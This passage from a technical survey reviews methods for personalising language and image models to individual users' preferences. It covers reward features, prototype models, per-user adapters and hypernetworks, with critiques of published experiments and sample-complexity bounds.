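Suppose the three features are brevity, warmth and technical depth, and Ruth makes four choices. The table gives the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

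| Ruth's choice | Brevity | Warmth | Technical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain answer over a long, technical one | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Short, cool answer over a longer, warm one | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Short, warm answer over a longer, cool one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm, plain answer over a cool, technical one of equal length | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With weights of zero, the model gives each choice a probability of 50%. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the best-fitting weights are about 0.82 for brevity, 0.23 for warmth and −0.53 for technical depth. These give Ruth's choices probabilities between 64% and 79%. Her second and third choices point in opposite directions on warmth, so its weight is small. If one answer in a new pair is two units briefer and one unit cooler than the other, the margin is about 1.4, so the model gives an 80% chance that Ruth picks the briefer one.

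Without the penalty, no set of weights would fit best, because weights of 2, 1 and −1 rank all four pairs correctly and each further doubling would improve the fit.

Four comparisons also leave Ruth's weights very uncertain. If we treat the penalty as a prior, the standard error of each weight falls only from 1 before her choices to between 0.8 and 0.9 after them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing methods of this kind for keeping only the best estimate and discarding the uncertainty.

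### Barreto and colleagues' experiments

Barreto and colleagues simulated users so that they could control how much the users disagreed. They took about 61,000 pairs of chatbot answers and computed 13 properties of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each property, which allows 8,192 different users. The reward-feature model, built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1, was not given these properties and had to learn its own features from the users' choices. The team trained it on 20 to 100 users and tested it on 500 new ones.

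Accuracy on new users rose with the number of raters. More disagreement made the pooled model worse, but hardly affected the reward-feature model if it had at least 32 features. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted new users' choices after training on 60 raters with moderate disagreement.

| Model | Comparisons per new user | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | None | 62.6 |
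| Pooled model with a new last layer for each user | 10 | 62.9 |
| Frozen language model with a small shared network and user weights | 10 | 55.4 |
| Reward features (32) | 1 | 54.8 |
| Reward features (32) | 5 | 58.9 |
| Reward features (32) | 10 | 70.5 |
| Reward features (32) | 30 | 76.6 |
| Reward features (32) | 90 | 79.0 |

Personalised weights work much better than the pooled model for a new user who supplies ten comparisons, but worse for one who supplies five. Shrinking the new user's weights towards the average user's should avoid most of that loss.

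The second row is a test of whether the features have to be learned from data that records who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues conclude that they do, because refitting the last layer of a pooled model gained almost nothing. But that layer has 1,024 weights per user, compared with 32 in their own model. Ten comparisons are very few for fitting 1,024 weights, which could explain part of the difference.

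They also put ten of each user's comparisons in the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which then did no better than chance. Perhaps a preference about adverbs was too unusual for either model to detect. But when the simulated user cared only about helpfulness, Gemini predicted 63.4% of choices with no examples and 62.0% with ten, so the examples didn't help there either. Both models date from 2024, and neither was trained to use such examples, as FSPO models are.

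No people took part in these experiments. In the closest substitute, eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on many people's preferences, stood in for users. When one was held out as the new user and provided 50 comparisons, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The team had first removed the pairs on which two or fewer reward models differed from the majority. This filtering makes personalisation look more useful than it would be on ordinary data.

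### LoRe and PAL

LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, learns each user's preferences without retraining the language model. An existing reward model turns each prompt-answer pair into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns a matrix that reduces these to a few basis rewards. A user's weights must be zero or more and add up to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards.

In the published results on PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0% of new users' choices from fewer than four comparisons each, against 61.0% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues got lower accuracies when they ran the method, and report that, according to LoRe's developers, a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the published figures. On corrected data from Community Alignment, a large collection of people's comparisons from five countries, LoRe did about 3 points worse than the reward model it started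 from. It overfitted, fitting 99.5% of its training comparisons but predicting only 61% of new ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a blend of prototypes. In one version, a prototype is an ideal point $p_k$, and users prefer whichever answer is closer to their own ideal:

$$r(x,y,u) = -\big\|f(x,y) - f(a_u)\big\|^2, \qquad a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k$$

The shared network $f$ determines which answers count as close to each other, and the weights are again non-negative and add up to one. An ideal point suits a taste like Tom's because it allows an answer to be too short, whereas a positive weight on brevity would favour an empty answer, as happened with P-DPO.

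The better-known results come from a second version, in which each prototype depends on the prompt and scores answers directly. This version is a factorised reward with $K$ features. Chen and colleagues report that, on Reddit summaries, PAL's accuracy exceeds that of P-DPO, the previous best method, by 1.7 percentage points for seen users and 36 percentage points for unseen users.

| Model | Seen users (%) | Unseen users (%) |
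|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO, separate vector per user | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| P-DPO, shared bank of vectors | 91.1 | 54.6 |
| PAL | 92.8 | 91.6 |

PAL received ten comparisons from each unseen user. P-DPO received none and used its generic vector for all unseen users, so it could hardly do better than pooled DPO. The task was also easy. As in P-DPO's first test, summary length decided every choice, so a single comparison is enough to tell whether a user prefers long or short summaries. The 36 points show that asking new users for comparisons can help a lot, but not that PAL uses those comparisons better than other methods would.

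Chen and colleagues also tried PAL on the image choices in Pick-a-Pic. It predicted 70.5% of choices, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a pooled model with over 150 times as many trained parameters. But PAL beat the existing models even with a single prototype, which gives all users the same modelled preferences, so this improvement doesn't come from personalisation.

### Fifty visual dimensions

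Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, found that personal weights made a much bigger difference in the same dataset. Their system, PAT, starts from about 500 visual attributes, such as art styles, colours and moods. A vision-language model marked which attributes were present in each of 50,000 images, and an autoencoder compressed the marks into 50 dimensions. A network then learned to score images on these dimensions, and the logistic regression described above fitted each user's weights. To help users with little data, PAT splits the weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, $w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$, and penalises only the deviation.

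PAT predicted 77.1% of held-out choices for 631 people, compared with 69.5% when everyone shared one set of weights. Splitting the weights mattered much less than having personal weights, since removing the split only lowered accuracy to 76.7%.

This is some of the strongest evidence that the approach works with real people, but these were seen users, whose comparisons also helped to train the scoring network. The gain may have been inflated, because people on Pick-a-Pic often judge several images for one prompt, so a random split can put the same image in both the training and the test data.

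### From weights to outputs

The most direct way to use a personal reward is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 answers per prompt from two Gemma 2 models, using 30 comparisons to fit each simulated user. The users preferred the personal model's pick to the pooled model's, and the personal model's advantage grew with the number of answers generated.

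Generating 40 answers is expensive, and Bose and colleagues suggest training one policy for each basis reward instead. Let $\pi_k$ be the best policy for basis reward $k$ alone. From the exact solution behind DPO, $\exp(\phi_k/\beta)$ is proportional to $\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy for user $u$ is therefore

$$\pi_u(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_{k}\left(\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_{u,k}}$$

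LoRe's weights add up to one, so the reference model cancels and leaves a weighted geometric mean of the policies. Suppose one policy favours the short necklace answer by 16 to 1, another favours the long one by 16 to 1, and Ruth's weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The blend then favours the short answer by 4 to 1. The formula applies to whole answers, so blending word by word is only an approximation. Bose and colleagues tested how well the rewards predict choices, but not how well this blending works.

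For images, PAT uses the gradient of the reward to adjust the random noise from which the image model starts, leaving the model itself unchanged. It takes 30 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the user's reward for the finished image. GPT-5.5, given a profile of each user's tastes, chose PAT's images over those of the unmodified model 63.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for Bai and colleagues' reproduction of PPD and 55.7% for adding a written profile to the prompt. PAT's images scored no better on four general measures of quality, so better general quality doesn't seem to explain the result. A comparison with images steered by the shared weights would have tested this more directly.

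Premier, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), combines user vectors instead of rewards. It learns a vector for each of 1,000 training users from 40 to 80 images that the user liked, with no rejected images, and feeds this vector into the image model. For a new user, it fits only the weights of a weighted sum of the training users' vectors. This worked better than fitting a new vector of 30,720 numbers directly when the user had fewer than eight liked images, but direct fitting scored higher with more images.

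With eight images per new user, Premier scored 0.689 on an automatic measure of how well images suit a user's taste, compared with 0.395 for the unmodified model. A separate adapter for each user scored slightly higher, at 0.710, but followed prompts less faithfully. In one case it produced two aeroplanes when the prompt specified three.

### Weights without fitting

*MoF* (Park, 2026) also removes the fitting step. A second network, the router, computes the weights directly from the user's history. It selects a few of several shared scoring heads, called facets, and averages their scores. MoF works with language models whose parameters are private. It chooses which items from the user's history to put in the prompt, generates several candidates with the language model, and picks the one with the highest score.

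Park trained MoF on 100 users and tested it on tasks such as predicting which tag a person would give a film. On new users it got 62.0% of tags right without fitting and 62.7% with it. HYDRA, an earlier method that trains a scoring head for each user, got 59.3%. Each of the three runs had 50 test users, so these percentages correspond to 93, 94 and 89 correct answers out of 150, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

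A larger test with 1,000 new users is more convincing. MoF predicted 57.7% of tags correctly without fitting, compared with 50.8% for a prompt containing four relevant items from the user's history. It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the facets, because replacing them with a single head in the smaller test lowered accuracy by only two points.

### Tastes outside the shared features

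All these methods assume that a new user's taste is a combination of what the model learned from other people. Suppose Ruth likes jokes, and none of the features measures humour. If two answers differ only in humour, $\Delta\phi$ is zero and the model gives each a 50% chance of being the one she prefers, however many comparisons she makes. If the funny answers in her comparisons also tend to be warm, the fit raises her weight on warmth, and she gets warmer answers without the jokes.

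A model that restricts the weights can represent fewer tastes. LoRe couldn't give Ruth her weight of −0.53 on technical depth, because it doesn't allow negative weights. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users with opposite tastes. With one feature, it predicted 50.9% of choices correctly, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89.0%. With two features, LoRe reached 88.8%, because the second feature could be the opposite of the first. PAL has a similar limit, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it won't generalise to users who fall outside the range of its prototypes.

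Most experiments can't reveal this problem, because the simulated new users differ only in how they combine the same features. In the 13-property simulation, for example, every new user's preferences depended only on those 13 properties. Premier provides some evidence of the problem. Its score for new users fell from 0.70 to 0.50 when it was trained on 100 users instead of 1,000, presumably because 100 people cover fewer tastes. And when Wang and colleagues wanted images in the style of particular video games, which were unlike the training data, they fitted a new vector directly instead of using the weighted sum.

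The features may also miss most of what real people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with a model that, like PAT, splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. On 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, it was 3 points more accurate than the reward model it started from. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all the improvement came from the shared part. For 60 new users, fitting deviations from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and using up to 50 comparisons never improved it. On PRISM, too, a user's own weights predicted their choices no better than another user's weights did.

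The method can find personal tastes when they exist. When the team planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But they planted them in the 4,096 numbers that the existing reward model produces for each answer. If those numbers don't reflect what people disagree about, or reflect it in a form that a weighted sum can't use, the method would miss even large disagreements.

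PAT's results fit this explanation. Personal weights raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% even with the scoring network frozen. Bai and colleagues had trained that network to tell visual attributes apart as well as to predict which image people generally prefer, so its features were more likely to include the things people differ on.

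## Training a separate model or adapter for each user

If no shared feature measures humour, fitting Ruth's feature weights can't teach the model that she likes jokes. A model trained on her own data can learn this, because training can change the network itself. But a few comparisons may not show which change she wants.

### A private adapter on a common base

The idea of giving each user a private adapter on a shared base model predates ChatGPT. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) lists a 2021 method, UserAdapter, that learns one prefix vector per user and keeps the rest of the model fixed. With LoRA and DPO, a developer would solve this problem for each user:

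$$\min_{A_u,\,B_u}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big(W_0 + B_uA_u;\; \mathcal{D}_u\big)$$

The base weights $W_0$ are the same for everyone, and $\mathcal{D}_u$ contains only user $u$'s comparisons.

The best-known version is OPPU ("One PEFT Per User", where PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning), from Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. It trains a shared adapter on other people's data to teach the model the task, and merges that adapter into the base model. It then freezes the merged model and trains a new adapter on one user's history. Even this method therefore pools some data, which leaves the private adapter to learn only how that user differs from everyone else.

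Tan and colleagues tested OPPU with Llama 2 7B on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines as a particular user would. For each task, they chose the 100 users with the longest histories. On film tagging, the private adapter raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. Putting four relevant items from the user's history in the prompt instead gave 62.2%, and combining the two gave 64.5%. The film task has 3,302 test questions, but some of the others have far fewer. On choosing which paper an author would cite, the private adapter raised accuracy from 65.9% to 68.3%, which is three more correct answers out of 123.

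The adapter had a clearer advantage when nothing in the user's history closely matched the question. On the task of writing paper titles, the team kept only the 100 least relevant items in each user's history. The prompting method's word-overlap score then fell from 0.505 to 0.475, the same score as with no personalisation, while the adapter's fell from 0.519 to 0.493.

### What separation gains and loses

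One argument for giving each user a separate model or adapter is that other users' data doesn't affect its weights. Tom's comparisons can't cancel Ines's, so there are no conflicting gradients. Choi and colleagues gave CoPL's reward model several adapters to reduce the same conflict, but each adapter still serves many people.

Another argument for separate training is that it doesn't average away unusual tastes. Methods that infer a user's preferences from a few examples depend on that user resembling people in the training data. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect such methods to serve an "iconoclastic" user badly and think only fine-tuning would help much. They didn't test this, but their view is more credible because they develop one of the methods they are criticising.

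With enough data, a private adapter can also fit preferences that no shared feature would capture. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes 50 adapters for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, each trained with DPO to prefer one arbitrary object, such as a bolt cutter. Offered four or five objects, the models picked the preferred one 88% of the time on average, up from 27% before training. The preferences were invented and had no noise, so the experiment shows what an adapter can represent but gives little indication of how many of a real person's choices it would need. The image experiment with three artificial scorers also suggests that separate models can fit preferences better given enough data, since they beat the shared model when each had unlimited labels.

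Ruth has made four comparisons. A private adapter of the size OPPU uses has 4.19 million parameters, and a huge number of parameter settings would rank all four pairs correctly. Some favour short answers in general. Others might favour answers without bullet points, or without some word that happened to appear in the rejected answers. All of these settings fit her data, so which one training produces depends heavily on where it starts and when it stops.

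Cai and colleagues say they learn the starting weights because of this overfitting. Their method builds on model-agnostic meta-learning, which copies the shared starting weights, takes a few gradient steps on one user's data, and measures the loss on other data from that user. It then adjusts the starting weights to reduce this loss across many users. The aim is a model that can adapt usefully to a user from a few comparisons.

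Sui and colleagues tested OPPU with user histories of different lengths. On sorting news articles into categories, it scored 79.3% with either one or 32 records per user, compared with 78.3% for the shared model. With full histories, which averaged 220 records, it scored 80.1%. On headlines, a single record raised the word-overlap score from 0.186 to 0.215, and about 270 records raised it only to 0.216. One headline contains little information about a person's style, so most of that gain probably isn't specific to the user.

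Someone with no data at all gets only the shared model.

### How much of an adapter is personal?

In October 2026, Sui and colleagues asked whether different users' private adapters learn the same things. They trained OPPU adapters for 49 to 101 users on each of four LaMP tasks. Each adapter changes 64 weight matrices, each with 4,096 outputs. The researchers looked for a small set of output directions that many users' changes shared.

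Their measure is the share of an adapter's "energy" that these directions capture. The energy of a change $D_u = B_uA_u$ is the sum of the squares of all its entries, written $\|D_u\|_F^2$. If the columns of $Q$ are the shared directions, all perpendicular and of length one, the share is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\|Q^{\top}D_u\|_F^2}{\|D_u\|_F^2}$$

For example, a change of 3 in one direction and 4 in a perpendicular one has an energy of 9 + 16 = 25, so the first direction accounts for 36% of it. Energy measures the size of a change to the weights, not its effect on the model's answers.

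For each matrix, the team found the 32 directions that captured the most energy in one group of users' adapters. These directions captured between 54.1% and 67.9% of the energy in other users' adapters, depending on the task. Random sets of 32 directions captured 0.78% (32 divided by 4,096).

That comparison makes the overlap look more impressive than it is, because random directions are a very weak baseline. Any two adapters trained on the same task from the same base model might change similar things, even if users had no lasting tastes. To test this, Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples among made-up users and trained new adapters on them. The table shows how much of the energy in real held-out users' adapters each set of 32 directions captured.

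| Task | Directions from real users (%) | Directions from shuffled users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 54.1 | 37.7 |
| News categories | 62.1 | 41.1 |
| Paper titles | 67.9 | 53.6 |
| Rewriting tweets | 62.0 | 46.2 |

Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the coverage remains when no user's data is kept together. Keeping each real user's data together adds 14 to 21 percentage points, which is good evidence that the users' adapters share something beyond the task. However, this effect is much smaller than the contrast with 0.78% suggests.

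Coverage can also be high when users want different things. Squaring removes the sign, so if Tom's adapter were the exact opposite of Ines's, the directions in hers would capture all of his energy. The finding is about the directions that users' adapters share, and each user may still need their own amounts along them.

The remaining 32% to 46% may still matter. In a related test on the model's internal states, an eight-dimensional space captured only 13% of the energy of the corrections needed for new film questions, but it kept 35% of the useful signal from the user's history. Energy can therefore be a poor guide to usefulness, and a low-energy part of an adapter might contain what makes Ruth unusual.

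Sui and colleagues also measured how strengthening each of eight shared directions would change the error on individual questions. The directions' rankings were more similar for two questions from the same user than for questions from different users, with average rank correlations of 0.15 versus 0.01 for film tags and 0.40 versus 0.06 for news. But most of the variation, 83% for film tags and 61% for news, was between questions from the same user, so which directions help depends at least as much on the question as on the user.

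### LINEUP: eight fitted numbers

These results led to LINEUP, which keeps nearly everything shared. It has a bank of 32 small adapters that it trains jointly on many users. For a new user, it works as follows:

1. The user's history selects a shortlist of 4 or 16 adapters from the bank.
2. The current question determines the weights of four adapters from the shortlist.
3. A code of eight numbers, $c_u$, makes a further correction to the model's internal state.

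In symbols, the change to the weights and the corrected internal state are

$$\Delta W_{u,x} = \sum_{k} w_{u,x,k}\,B_kA_k, \qquad h' = h + V c_u$$

where $w_{u,x,k}$ is the weight of adapter $k$ for user $u$ and question $x$, $h$ is the internal state at a middle layer, and $V$ is a shared matrix. LINEUP estimates the code from the user's history and then improves it with ten gradient steps. Nothing else changes for that user. So it fits eight numbers per person, where OPPU fits 4.19 million.

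The shared training did not include the test users, most of whom had long histories. LINEUP had the best average on all 12 metrics, two for each of six tasks. The table shows one metric per task. The last three rows measure word overlap with what the user wrote.

| Task | No personalisation | History in prompt | OPPU | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (% correct) | 47.0 | 55.2 | 61.9 | 64.5 |
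| News categories (% correct) | 78.3 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| Product ratings (average error in stars) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Rewriting tweets | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP also beat OPPU on three longer writing tasks, but some of its leads over the strongest competitor are small. On news it was 0.4 percentage points ahead of PerFit, a method that adds a personal shift to the model's internal states, and LINEUP's score varied by about 0.5 points between runs. The product test has only 112 questions, so LINEUP's lead there is about two stars of error summed over all of them.

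LINEUP uses much more information about a person than the eight numbers contain, so its results do not show that eight numbers can replace 4.19 million. On film tags, it scored 63.4% without any code, 63.9% with the code estimated from the history, and 64.5% after fitting. Nearly all the improvement over the unpersonalised model came from the shared bank. The user's history still mattered a great deal, because replacing the shortlist with a random one cut accuracy from 63.4% to 49.7%.

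When the question did not influence the weights, the version with no code scored 58.5%, below OPPU's 61.9%. So part of LINEUP's advantage comes from adapting to the question, which OPPU has no separate mechanism for. A fairer test of private adapters would add a private adapter to LINEUP's question-dependent bank.

### Generating an adapter instead of training it

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. It can turn a user's data into an adapter in one pass, without any training for that user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Profile-to-PEFT. A language model summarises the user's history, and the system adds past items relevant to the current question and converts the text into a vector. A small hypernetwork takes that vector, plus a code for each position in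 the language model, and outputs the adapter matrices $A_u$ and $B_u$.

The hypernetwork $H_\psi$ learns from many users at once:

$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(W_0 + H_\psi(p_u);\,\mathcal{D}_u^{\mathrm{later}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_u$ is the user's profile and $\mathcal{D}_u^{\mathrm{later}}$ is what the user did afterwards. The gradient passes through the generated adapter into $\psi$, so nobody has to train private adapters first as examples to copy. Generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to train one with OPPU.

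On randomly chosen new users, Profile-to-PEFT got 44.2% of film tags right and OPPU 39.1%, but OPPU did better on news (78.1% against 71.6%) and product ratings. A second test used people whose profiles were unlike those in the training data, where OPPU should do better if unusual users need their own training. Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.1% accuracy on the classification tasks and OPPU 52.8%, though OPPU was still better at product ratings. However, an unusual profile may reflect unusual topics more than unusual taste.

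It is also unclear how well the generated adapters captured individual users' preferences. Shuffling the profiles lowered the result from 58.1% to 53.5%, about the same as with no personalisation, but replacing them with random profiles lowered it only to 57.0%.

Sui and colleagues ran both methods and found mostly the opposite. OPPU beat Profile-to-PEFT on five of six tasks, scoring 61.9% against 52.1% on film tags. They used the people with the longest histories, the condition that favours private training most, while the earlier comparison sampled people at random. This difference in sampling probably explains some of the reversal, but the base models also differed.

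In September 2026, Augenstein and colleagues compared the options for models small enough to run on a phone. Each new user supplied eight examples of their writing, and every method used all eight. One method put the examples in the prompt of a model trained to use them that way. Another trained the common adapter further on them. A third passed them to a hypernetwork, which uses the phone's language model to read them. The table gives average word-overlap scores for Gemma 3 1B with adapters of rank 32. The figures in brackets are the share of users whose score was higher than with the common adapter.

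| Method | Product reviews | Reddit posts | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common adapter | 33.4 | 26.9 | 41.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 33.8 (61%) | 26.7 (41%) | 41.7 (48%) |
| Adapter trained per user | 33.5 (56%) | 26.9 (50%) | 41.9 (49%) |
| Adapter generated per user | 34.8 (87%) | 28.2 (83%) | 42.3 (53%) |

Generated adapters had the highest average in 11 of the 12 combinations of task, model and rank. Their performance on reviews depended on having the right user's data. With another user's examples, the score fell to 33.1, below that of the common adapter.

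But the trained adapters got only two gradient steps, each on four examples, so they could hardly differ from the common adapter they started from. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that having so few examples puts the adapters at a disadvantage, but argue that it is realistic for phones. The test is fair for that situation, though it is poor evidence of how well private adapters can work with a long history.

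The ranking also depends on the measure. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts the words a user wrote. On Reddit posts, the trained adapters improved cross-entropy for 94% of users, while the generated adapters improved it for only 5%.

LatentPersonal, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, generates much less. It keeps one shared adapter and infers 16 numbers per user, $z_u$, which control how strongly each of its directions acts:

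$$\Delta W_u = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A$$

For instance, if the third direction made answers shorter, Ruth's third number could be large and Ines's negative. A small network computes the numbers from the language model's internal states as the model reads the user's examples. Training penalises codes far from a standard normal distribution, as in VPL. When Chen and colleagues swapped codes between users, performance fell, so the codes contain some information specific to each user.

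Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on new users from four datasets, and GPT-4.1 mini scored from 1 to 10 how well the content of the responses suited each user. With one example per user, LatentPersonal averaged 5.2, against 5.0 for an adapter fine-tuned on the user's examples and 4.9 for Profile-to-PEFT. With eight examples, the averages were 6.3, 6.1 and 6.2, though the fine-tuned adapter was slightly ahead on two of the datasets, HiCUPID and PIR. The gaps are smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.4 in each HiCUPID score. The test left out OPPU because it relies on long histories, so it doesn't show whether LatentPersonal's 16 numbers would be enough for someone with hundreds of examples. As with shared reward features, LatentPersonal can't represent a taste that needs a direction outside the shared adapter.

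Hypernetworks can also generate adapters for image models. *HyperAlign* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that produces new adapter weights while an image is being generated, to raise the image's reward. The weights depend on the prompt and the unfinished image, not on the user.

### From past texts to comparisons

OPPU, LINEUP, Profile-to-PEFT, LatentPersonal and the adapters for phones all learn to reproduce what a user wrote, a label the user chose or some other target response. None of them learns from comparisons, partly because people leave behind plenty of text but rarely compare pairs of answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) criticises personalised reward models such as PAL, VPL and LoRe on the same grounds, since they all need labelled pairs from each user.

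The designs are easy to adapt to comparisons because a developer can replace the loss with DPO and leave the adapter or hypernetwork unchanged. The reward features of Barreto and colleagues already use a division of labour similar to LINEUP's to learn from comparisons.

A private DPO adapter could also use the shared policy as its reference model, so that the penalty discourages Ruth's policy from moving far from the shared one. The developer would still have to stop training early, because Ruth has judged each pair only once.

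These amounts of data don't carry over to preference comparisons, which convey at most one bit each. A 200-word review gives the model a target at every word, and a film tag chosen from 15 options can convey up to 3.9 bits. Eight comparisons are therefore much weaker evidence than eight pieces of writing, and private adapters would probably overfit them more. It's also unknown whether adapters trained on comparisons would share as much energy as those in the October study.

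People's writing may not show what they want to read. Ruth could write long emails and still prefer short answers. In most LaMP tasks, users also have different inputs, so an adapter can improve by learning someone's usual topics and vocabulary. *PEFT-U* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark from tasks where people can respond differently to the same input. This is closer to the disagreement between Ines and Tom, and fitting a separate reward model to each user's comparisons is closer still.

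## How many users and comparisons per user are needed

Ruth's four comparisons are too few to train a private adapter on their own, but they may be enough if the model has already learned most of what it needs from other people's comparisons. Whether it has depends on how many people made comparisons, how many each person made, and how their tastes differ.

### Counting the unknowns

A rough way to compare the approaches is to count the parameters each has to estimate. Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of 1,000 fixed features, and 1,000 users have each made 20 comparisons. Suppose also that every user's weights are a mixture of the same eight sets of 1,000 weights.

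| Approach | Numbers to estimate | Comparisons available | Extra numbers for a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1,000 for each user | 20 from each user | 1,000 |
| Shared directions | 16,000 in total | 20,000 in total | 8 |
| Pooled model | 1,000 in total | 20,000 in total | 0 |

Of the shared model's 16,000 numbers, 8,000 describe the directions and the other 8,000 are weights, eight for each of the 1,000 users. Twenty answers from each user are too few to estimate the 1,000 numbers in a separate model. The pooled model has plenty of data, but it is wrong about everyone who differs from the average, and more data would not remove that error.

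This count is only a heuristic. Each number may take many comparisons to estimate, because one comparison carries little information, but real models start from trained weights and rarely have to learn everything from scratch. The count still shows why adding users helps. With $m$ users, the shared model has $8 + 8{,}000/m$ numbers to estimate per user, which is 88 for 100 users, 16 for 1,000 and 8.8 for 10,000.

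The ranking of the three approaches changes as each user makes more comparisons. In ordinary linear regression, estimating $p$ numbers from a much larger number $N$ of noisy observations adds an average squared error of about $p/N$ times the noise variance. Suppose that, in the same units, treating all users alike adds a permanent error of 0.5, and describing every user's taste with only eight directions adds 0.05. The total errors are then roughly as follows.

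| Comparisons per user | Pooled | Shared directions | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.85 | Too few to fit |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.21 | Too few to fit |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The pooled model is best up to about 33 comparisons per user, shared directions from there to about 20,000, and separate models after that. These crossing points depend entirely on the two permanent errors, whose values are invented. If eight directions described everybody exactly, separate models would never become as accurate as shared directions. For scale, the average person in Pick-a-Pic made about 160 comparisons.

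### Bounds for shared adapters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, prove a version of this count for adapters. Each user's reward model has a weight matrix with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, and training changes it by $BW_u$. All users share the matrix $B$, which has $k$ columns, while $W_u$ belongs to user $u$. For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows in proportion to

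$$d_1 d_2 \ \text{ (separate full models)}, \qquad k\Big(\frac{d_1}{m} + d_2\Big) \ \text{ (shared } B\text{)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here accuracy means the average reward lost by using the learned policies instead of the best ones. With $d_1 = 1{,}000$, $d_2 = 1$, $k = 8$ and 1,000 users, the two expressions are 1,000 and 16, exactly the per-user counts above.

The saving is smaller for the adapters that language models normally use. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full copy has 16.8 million numbers per user, and a separate adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. With 1,000 users, sharing $B$ reduces this to about 32,800 per user, because each user still needs their own $W_u$, which is as large as $B$. Most of the saving therefore comes from using an adapter at all, and sharing $B$ can at best halve the adapter's size per user.

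The effect of the target accuracy on this requirement is less clear. Liu and colleagues state that the number of comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward. But they derive this from a bound with a square root over the whole expression, which gives $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the loss would then take four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

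There is also a part of the error that more comparisons per user don't remove:

$$\Big(\frac{\Sigma_{\mathrm{tail}}}{m}\Big)^{1/4}$$

$\Sigma_{\mathrm{tail}}$ measures how much of the users' true preferences lies outside the best $k$ shared directions. It is zero only if those directions fully describe everyone's preferences. Because of the fourth root, reducing $\Sigma_{\mathrm{tail}}$ by a factor of 100 shrinks this term only by a factor of about three. The bound for an individual user also includes a term for that user's distance from the shared directions, so results for someone with unusual tastes can be much worse than average.

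Their experiment used 5,373 comparisons of Reddit summaries from each of five people. The shared adapter predicted 74.7% of choices with Llama 3 8B, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method. Sharing should matter most when there are many users and few comparisons from each, which is far from what this experiment tested.

### Bounds for PAL

PAL describes each user as a blend of $K$ prototypes, here ideal points in a space of $D$ dimensions. For $m$ seen users with $n$ comparisons each, Chen and colleagues prove that the error above that of the best such model is at most of order

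$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + KD + Km}{mn}}$$

The numerator is again the number of unknowns: $D^2$ for the shared distance measure, $KD$ for the prototypes and $K$ for each user's weights. The denominator is the total number of comparisons. Once there are at least about $D^2$ users, the expression reduces to $\sqrt{K/n}$, so the number of comparisons needed from each user depends on $K$ instead of $D$. An earlier analysis without prototypes required a number of comparisons per user proportional to $D$.

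A space of 1,000 dimensions, however, would need about a million users, while PRISM has 1,500. Although the number of comparisons needed is proportional to $K$, eight prototypes can need far more than eight comparisons. Even ignoring the constants, $\sqrt{8/n}$ only falls to 0.1 at 800 comparisons.

For unseen users, the bound has two parts:

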